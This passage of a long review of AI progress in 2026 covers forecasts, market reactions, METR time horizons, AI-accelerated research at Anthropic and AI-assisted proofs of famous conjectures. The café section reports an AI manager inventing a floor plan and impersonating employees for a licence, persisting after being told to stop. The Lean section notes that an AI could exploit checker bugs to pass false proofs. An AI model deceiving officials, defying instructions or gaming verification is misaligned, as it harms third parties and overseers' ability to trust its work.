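| Organizing | Plan a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Not close |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not quite | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
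| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour story game from one paragraph | Probably done | Make an excellent story or text game, such as a text adventure lasting ten hours | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The unclear cases show that even careful predictions can be hard to settle. Cotra thought agents had every ability needed to plan a birthday party, but she knew of no case in which one had done so from start to finish. Fable suspected that it had happened without anyone reporting it, and Sol disagreed. Fable at first counted the four-minute film as done, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. AI had by then settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told Cotra that it still couldn't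 explain its results well enough to write the paper. She decided that AI had passed the test "in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of tasks completed supports this only weakly. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if successes came at an even pace. By then it had completed two for certain, one probably and one arguably. Her conclusion depends more on how far AI had exceeded her expectations in mathematics, where a computer can check the work. AI had not exceeded her expectations in organizing events.

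### "Something Big Is Happening"

Until February the excitement was mostly among programmers and people who followed AI closely. Coast FM's news report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said the result for Opus 4.6 had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". That month Matt Shumer, the chief executive of a company that sells an AI writing assistant, posted *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay of about 5,000 words addressed to friends and family outside the industry. It had 65 million views on X within two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, and Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening* later put the figure at more than 80 million. However, om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) doubted that many people had finished reading it.

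*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), in the version Fortune published, compared the moment to February 2020, when few people took Covid seriously. Shumer wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical part of his job. He said he would describe an app and leave for four hours while the AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, clicked through the app to test it and fixed what it found unsatisfactory. He said the result was "usually perfect". He argued that lawyers, accountants, doctors and other professionals would soon have the same experience, and he repeated Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs. He recommended paying for the best models, practicing for an hour a day and saving money.

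Shumer's account of his own work broadly matched what other programmers were reporting, although Karpathy, a much more accomplished programmer, had just warned people to watch the same kind of agents closely. Shumer's inference from programming to every other office job was much weaker. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón objected that the evidence was almost entirely personal. He also rejected the comparison with Covid, because a technology, unlike a virus, has to get past regulators, purchasing departments and questions of liability. Shumer had partly anticipated this, writing that regulation, liability and institutional inertia would slow adoption, but he thought they would only delay the change.

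Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who work on AI policy, accepted that AI could do long and complex tasks at record speed but disliked the alarm. Shumer had complained that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied that AI gave ordinary people more power, because anyone could now build an app from a few sentences. They worried that frightened voters would push legislators to restrict AI. By then Shumer had said he had not meant to scare people.

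He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it would almost certainly do that task nearly perfectly in six months, but six months later Cotra could not find an agent that had organized a birthday party.

### Falling share prices and the Citrini scenario

Share prices also fell that month, after Anthropic released plug-ins on January 30 for Claude Cowork, a version of its agent for office work. One of the plug-ins reviewed contracts. On February 3 the shares of Thomson Reuters and RELX, which both sell legal information, fell by roughly 15%, and many software companies' shares fell too. Shumer said that software companies lost $1 trillion in value in one week. The contract plug-in consisted largely of written instructions for a model that customers already had. Investors were reacting less to a new ability than to the prospect that AI companies would compete with the software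 firms they had been supplying.

On February 22, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large companies is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Firms use AI to replace office workers, who then spend less. Firms that lose sales as a result cut costs by buying more AI and laying off more people, and well-paid workers who have lost their jobs stop paying their mortgages. Citrini presented it as a scenario, not a prediction.

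The next day, shares of several companies named in the memo fell, including DoorDash and American Express. Nothing about their businesses had changed over the weekend, so the memo is a likely cause, although news about American tariffs was also unsettling investors. Newspapers often grouped these falls with IBM's drop of about 13% the same day, but IBM's had a different cause, a claim about what a product could do. Anthropic had explained how Claude Code could help modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use and from which IBM earns money.

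Several economists and market analysts disputed the scenario. Noah Smith called it a scary bedtime story. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that technologies that make production cheaper normally lower prices and raise real incomes, and that companies would adopt AI gradually. He also noted that job postings for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. Job losses alone would not make demand collapse, because the money that firms save on wages goes to their owners, to customers through lower prices, or to AI companies. Demand could collapse, but only if these groups left most of that money unspent and the government did little to help.

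Thomson Reuters and some other software companies regained part of their losses on February 24, when Anthropic announced that its agents would work with their products. Within a month, a contract-reviewing plug-in, a piece of fiction and a partnership had each moved share prices sharply, so those prices are poor evidence of what AI can do.

### New abilities and new users

Wiblin argues that opinion about AI has swung up and down since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.5 stood out from the trend no more than GPT-5 had, yet many people who had been disappointed by GPT-5 took Opus 4.5 as proof that everything had changed.

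Some of the change in opinion came from people catching up with tools that already existed. The programmer Armin Ronacher recalled in *A Year Of Vibes* (2025) that in June 2025, five months before Opus 4.5, he was already using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off". Even Karpathy's December post was about learning to combine what had become available over the previous year. Shumer claimed that free versions of AI products were more than a year behind the paid ones. If so, someone who had last tried a free chatbot in 2024 and then paid for Claude in February 2026 would have seen at least two years of progress at once.

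But this can't explain why heavy users changed their minds. Karpathy was already using agents daily in October. The programmer Max Woolf, whom Willison quotes, kept trying to defeat the new models with tasks that would have taken him months, and the models kept completing them correctly. He called them "an order of magnitude better" than models released just months earlier, and complained that he couldn't say so without sounding like a promoter. Such users most likely changed their minds because steady improvement had made agents good enough that delegating work to them saved time.

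Later evidence also suggests that the trend itself steepened. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal work in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings. The acceleration couldn't have been what convinced programmers in December 2025, because two months of faster progress would have been far too little to distinguish from the old trend.

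## 2026: whether the gains carried over to ordinary work and profit

By mid-2026 most people who followed AI closely accepted that agents could write working software. They now argued about whether success in code and mathematics would extend to other office work, and whether it would be profitable. In July Wiblin called the idea that AI is useless "effectively a dead argument", since customers were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on it. He was much less sure about messy tasks, and he considered the gap between messy and tidy work one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

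### Longer tasks and freelance projects

METR's time horizons, which express the difficulty of a task as the time it takes a skilled person, remained the most closely watched evidence of progress. METR changed its tasks and methods along the way, so its estimates are only roughly comparable:

| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | about 4 minutes |
| March 2025 | best public model | about 1 hour |
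| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models, on new and harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reported that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. At the seven-month rate, a task length of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, almost four times as long.

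Wiblin lists four reasons not to read too much into the chart:

1. The tasks are clearly specified jobs in software, machine learning and computer security, probably the work AI does best.
2. Software engineering is only part of AI research, and it takes up less of researchers' time as AI does more of it. The rest could lag by many years.
3. The people whom METR times have never seen the code before. Someone who works with it every day would be much faster.
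4. Success half the time is far too low for an employer who wants to do without staff.

METR agrees with much of this. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model that can complete 27-hour software tasks might manage only 16-minute tasks in a field where its horizon is a hundredth as long.

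Statisticians have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours could really be 5 or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

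The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work because it consists of real freelance projects. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Marcus had guessed in May that Mythos Preview would score under 20%. His guess was only about that model, but six months later Fable 5.2 scored about twice his limit.

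This is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond code, but it comes from the model's developer, and scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the judge. The professional's version was still better on nearly 59% of the projects.

### The reception of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. Wiblin was most shocked by one graph in the hundreds of pages of accompanying documents. It showed Claude's score on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of AI ability. The score had risen steadily for two years, then jumped with Mythos. Wiblin estimated that the jump represented six months of progress in three. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a higher estimate in its title.

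Skeptics thought the reaction exaggerated, and Marcus called the panic misplaced. Some questioned the graph itself. "Over Eight Months of Progress in Two" raises the possibility that Anthropic tuned its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's. The jump might instead have been real but temporary. Mythos was reportedly about five times as large as earlier Claude models, and larger models generally do better. Wiblin leaned toward this explanation because Claude went back to improving at its old rate in the next two months, even though Anthropic's researchers were by then using Mythos in their work. He warned that two data points were too few to settle the question.

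Later evidence suggests that there was more than one jump. METR found in November that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in the year since October 2025. If Claude had made six months of progress in three and then returned to its old rate, it would have made 15 months of progress in a year, or 18 if it had made eight months of progress in two. METR used the same index, though, so its finding is open to the same objection, that Anthropic's own benchmarks make its models look better than they are.

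Anthropic also reported that within weeks Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in important software. The count is the company's own, but the people who maintain a program can check such claims fairly easily by testing whether a reported flaw is real.

### AI's help with AI research

Anthropic argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and set out its evidence in mid-2026 in *When AI builds itself*, which Jack Clark co-wrote. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures and that the company had just filed to go public.

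Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic cautioned that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program is, so the result doesn't mean that real training became 52 times as fast.

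In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

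Anthropic also tested models' judgment, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It had various models suggest a next step at each one. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong at one moment in ten, those rates imply that the model's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time. The model would then be useful for a second opinion but a poor replacement for the researcher.

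The staff survey is the weakest part of the evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. People tend to overestimate what AI does for them, as METR's first trial with programmers showed. METR (2026) had also criticized the survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

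According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold uplift, taken literally, would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely. A fourfold gain requires AI to remove three-quarters of each person's work, and writing code is only part of that work.

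To measure the effect on progress directly, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) considers the finding significant but points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

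The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report that August, the company wrote that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had already passed that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The confidence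 interval is too wide to show for certain whether the true figure is above or below 2.

METR's second trial with programmers had suffered because people refused to work without AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment published on November 30, avoided this problem by giving everyone AI and randomly assigning each participant either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. But this task can be scored by timing the program, so the result provides little evidence about whether a newer model helps people choose what to research.

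Even fully automating research staff might not speed up progress much, because companies also need chips to run experiments. A researcher told Wiblin that work that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code. Yet the field did not advance hundreds of times faster, partly because the remaining problems were harder. Mowshowitz was more alarmed, because METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, a forecast that can be checked in November 2027.

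### Work that is harder to check

AI companies' data on their own work were more mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November the company published success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so they were unreliable even on tasks much shorter than the longest ones described in September. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

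In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these figures to attack forecasts that rely on time horizons. He extended METR's results for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and estimated 26.7 hours for the best model in September. OpenAI's estimate for its own work implies a horizon of about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9 minutes, so Naam's figure was 133 times the first and 177 times the second. When he compared the same models, the gaps were still 33-fold and 41-fold.

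Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the difference in ability. Employees sometimes give an agent tasks that it can't do, for example because it lacks access to the right files. If 15% of tasks are like that, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon will be very short. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, is far ahead. But the figures come from work that employees wanted done, so an employer would learn more from them than from METR's chart.

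METR added tasks that require judgment to its November tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

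Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in an agent that has to check its own work. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. The sample is narrow because the tasks came from one small research group, but the graders knew exactly what good work looked like.

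Wiblin's July review covers several tests that come closer to whole jobs:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single, clearly specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, where a good human player might make over $60,000 |
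| AI Village | Real projects, such as organizing an event | $2,000 raised for charity, and 23 people at an event in a park |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | Fable completed everything in about 3% of tasks |

AI models graded the answers in the first test, though less than a year earlier the same kind of grader had judged the human answers better.

The company Andon Labs put AI in charge of real businesses. At its café in Stockholm, an AI manager named Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for outdoor seating, using a floor plan it had made up. Mona ordered 120 eggs that the café couldn't cook, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering the day's food. It also impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol license, and when people told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In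 about two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. If the café had no other income, it spent about $26,000.

Funds for Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, which had an AI manager named Luna, fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handled day-to-day work fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. Many businesses started by people also lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs had no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The losses are therefore weaker evidence of poor management than the mistakes, some of which no competent manager would make. Wiblin considered it a partial success that the businesses operated at all.

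The gap exists mainly because training works best with plenty of quick feedback. If an automatic test takes one minute, a single computer can run it 1,440 times a day. A café owner may need months to learn whether a new menu works, and even then the weather or a competitor might explain the result. Developers also have commercial reasons to focus on programming, since programmers are expensive and better coding agents help build the next model.

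Progress does not always speed up on tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI found no speed-up on one of the four measures it examined in April, although a computer scores that test too. Models taking it must write machine learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare with, but suggested that developers had not been training models for such conditions. Models may therefore improve most on work that resembles their training. Wiblin knew of no measure that could show whether the gap between messy and tidy work was closing.

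### Whether the spending will pay

In 2024, doubts about returns on AI investment rested partly on the companies' low revenue, but by 2026 that revenue was far higher. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. By May, Anthropic's monthly revenue multiplied by 12 had reached $47 billion. Wiblin noted that if the company's revenue kept growing at its recent pace, it would match the world's current GDP by early 2028.

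That pace did not last. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's report on the company's November 2 securities filing. This was 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown about 144%. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow a little under fivefold in a year, which is still extraordinary but far below the 85-fold annual rate Wiblin had calculated for the first months of 2026.

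Ed Zitron, who had been predicting the end of an AI bubble since 2024, did not change his view. Zitron (2026), in *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, concedes that language models are interesting and can speed up "small units of work". But he argues that nobody can trust them to get things right every time, and that the results don't justify more than a trillion dollars of investment. His examples include half an hour of trial and error with AI to fix his son's Minecraft add-on. Asked to imagine what AI might do in a year, he answered, "the same thing, I guess?" That forecast can't be checked until August 2027, but the same forecast made in August 2025 would have been wrong, at least about software and freelance projects.

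His argument about cost is stronger than his argument about usefulness. The best reply is that Anthropic does not lose money on each answer it sells. According to Wiblin, its gross margin on running the models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, also rose by half after December 2025, so old chips were holding their value better than many people had expected. But gross margin excludes the cost of research and of training new models. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion. Wiblin thought the industry would need around $600 billion a year in revenue to earn a good return on the data centers of 2026, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic's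 combined annual revenue to be running at over $200 billion by December.

High revenue for AI companies doesn't prove that their customers profit. In October 2026 the investment firm Apollo found no payoff from AI outside technology companies. Companies that buy AI might be wasting their money, or the benefits might take time to appear in their accounts, as happened when factories adopted electric motors. A firm that saves time with AI may pass the saving on to customers through lower prices, in which case its profits won't rise even though the technology works.

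Investors were also growing nervous about AI spending. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, in which the share who said companies were investing too much exceeded the share who said too little by a record 38 percentage points. The survey also found that 52% expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months, a forecast that anyone can check in May 2027. A fund manager can hold these views about spending and still believe that AI works very well.

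Stringham, whose company helps mid-sized firms use AI, thinks investors are right to ask about returns, but he believes the value lies in unglamorous work. For example, when a professional services firm takes on a new client, it may have to sort hundreds or thousands of documents. He says this once took junior staff up to a week and can take less than a day with AI. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is narrow enough for a firm to test against its own records.

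### "Responsible AI scepticism"

By the end of 2026 some skeptics accepted nearly all the evidence of progress. They didn't dismiss AI systems as stochastic parrots or predict that deep learning was about to hit a wall. Williams calls this position "responsible AI scepticism" and counts Arvind Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among its holders. These skeptics doubt what Williams calls the superintelligence perspective, which holds that AI will largely automate AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams thinks this perspective is right about the direction of change but probably wrong about its speed and scale.

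One of his reasons is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Caplan used much the same rule in 2023 and admitted within months that it had misled him about GPT-4. The rule may work better for the economy than for exam results, because new technologies have usually taken decades to change how people live. Williams grants that none of the skeptics' arguments is decisive and that society should take seriously the possibility that the skeptics are wrong.

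His position is hard to refute as stated, because "slower than its proponents expect" has no date, and almost no single event would prove wrong a skeptic who admits that the other side may be right. It becomes testable if the skeptic gives probabilities for other people's forecasts. Clark gave at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. If that happens, a skeptic who gave it 10% would have a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than Clark's 0.16 (lower is better). If it doesn't, the skeptic would score 0.01 and Clark 0.36. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would provide an earlier test.

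The prediction that superintelligence will be more uneven than enthusiasts expect is harder to test, because almost any system will be worse at some things than at others. To make it testable, a skeptic would have to say in advance which kinds of work AI will still do badly at a given date, such as running a café at a profit.

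## Autumn 2026: how the AI mathematical proofs were received

Mathematics offered a cleaner test than freelance projects or cafés. People had written down its famous open problems long before AI could attempt them, and a computer can check a proof. Within six months of 2026, AI systems helped to settle four of the best known:

| Date | Problem | The question in plain terms | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
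| May 20 | Unit distance problem | If you mark many points on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one inch apart? | More than in the grid-like patterns that mathematicians had thought best |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes problem | If water or air starts out flowing smoothly, do the equations of fluid motion keep it smooth forever? | No, the flow can break down when an outside force acts on it |
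| October 6 | Unique Games Conjecture | For many problems of finding the best arrangement, is it extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods? | Yes |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis | Are prime numbers spread about as evenly as if chance had placed them? | Yes |

The first three results came from OpenAI's models and the fourth from Anthropic's Claude. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the last problem using a lottery in which each whole number *x* has a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. Up to a million, the lottery would produce about 78,627 primes on average, and the actual number is 78,498. According to the Riemann Hypothesis, this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

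The October release was by far the largest, with 372 results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called it "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". One of its proofs showed that randomness adds no power to programs with very little memory. The release also included a faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the gain was so small that Aaronson didn't expect anyone to use it soon.

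### What a Lean check establishes

On November 20 Levent Alpöge published a short note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, the language that lets a computer check each step. He did not publish a proof that people could read. Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, had explained how to judge such code. There are four questions to ask:

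1. Does the code state the theorem correctly? Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A careless Lean version that allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid? A small program called the kernel checks each step, and a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through.

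According to Xena, about 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, but in around 38 of those cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

The Riemann proof passed verification quickly. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. By 21:19, two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof met all four conditions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof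 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that a separate check at the University of Waterloo also finished that day without errors.

There had been some reason to worry about the fourth question. Aaronson pointed out on November 20 that past bugs in the kernel had allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. But con-leche, one of the two independent checkers, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he began experimental projects of this kind in July. He had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

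### A refutation that failed

On the day of the announcement, someone on X claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in the proof. On November 23, two days after the certification, the same person wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann" and linked to a paper.

The third of the four checks tested this allegation directly. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The statement, which is one line long, is that all the zeros of a particular function have real part ½, apart from the well-understood ones at the negative even numbers. To sustain the allegation, a critic would have to show that this line is wrong or that several checkers written by different people all failed.

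The journalist Jesse Singal (2026) traced how the claim spread. Four accounts with between about 170,000 and 264,000 followers reposted it, and the betting site Polymarket mentioned it. Singal writes that Gary Marcus also sided with the critic and helped spread the claim. It isn't clear whether Marcus or the others later corrected themselves. In his essay of November 22, Marcus mentioned no flaw and wrote that Alpöge "appears to have proven" the hypothesis.

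### Who did what

Alpöge takes credit for the starting point in the note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had been trying to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe".

His example concerns an older proof of a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That proof uses a function that equals zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Drawing on ideas from the simplified setting, the two of them tried to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the surprising length of the chain. To study the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed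 √*X* links, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million.

Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof. His timeline of the main steps covers about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, and starts with one of the results that OpenAI had just released. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, notes that Anthropic has not published the full logs. Outsiders therefore can't check Alpöge's account of who did what or count the failed attempts.

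### How unexpected it was

Anthropic had already given Claude the same problem, the Riemann hypothesis. In August Anthropic reported that the model had failed to resolve it but had proved something new on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". By mid-October AI had proved a weaker version, which Aaronson thought already had most of the consequences for number theory. At a dinner on November 19, someone asked him whether the full proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

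On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of a proof moved from the 2040s in July to about 2035 just before the announcement. These dates probably make forecasters look more surprised than they were, because many people enter a forecast and don't come back to revise it. If 100 people gave dates in the 2040s in July and 40 of them changed theirs to 2029 in October, the median would still be in the 2040s, even though everyone who had considered the new evidence chose 2029. For this reason, Mowshowitz assumes the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, "but not anything like 2026".

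Claude did no better. When someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

Within a week of the Riemann announcement, some bettors pushed the market's probability that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP, perhaps the most famous open problem left, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz called the rise an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

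### Marcus on guidance, checking and transfer

Marcus called the Riemann proof amazing but argued that people were misreading it. He wrote that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's account supports him on how the work began. Claude's failure in the summer also supports him, but it is weak evidence about what AI could do by November, because the OpenAI result that Alpöge started from did not exist in the summer. Neuroskeptic reports that other AI agents were producing serious proofs with no human input by late November, so AI doesn't need an exceptional mathematician for every hard problem, even if it needed one for this problem.

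He also objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long and, so far as he had heard, introduced no new techniques or concepts. But according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), Alpöge said the page count had been a joke. Within days there were versions of 300,000 and then 76,000 lines of Lean. The shortest version is less than half a percent of the original length, and Rubinstein has confirmed it by computer. Experts cited by Neuroskeptic consider the proof brilliantly creative.

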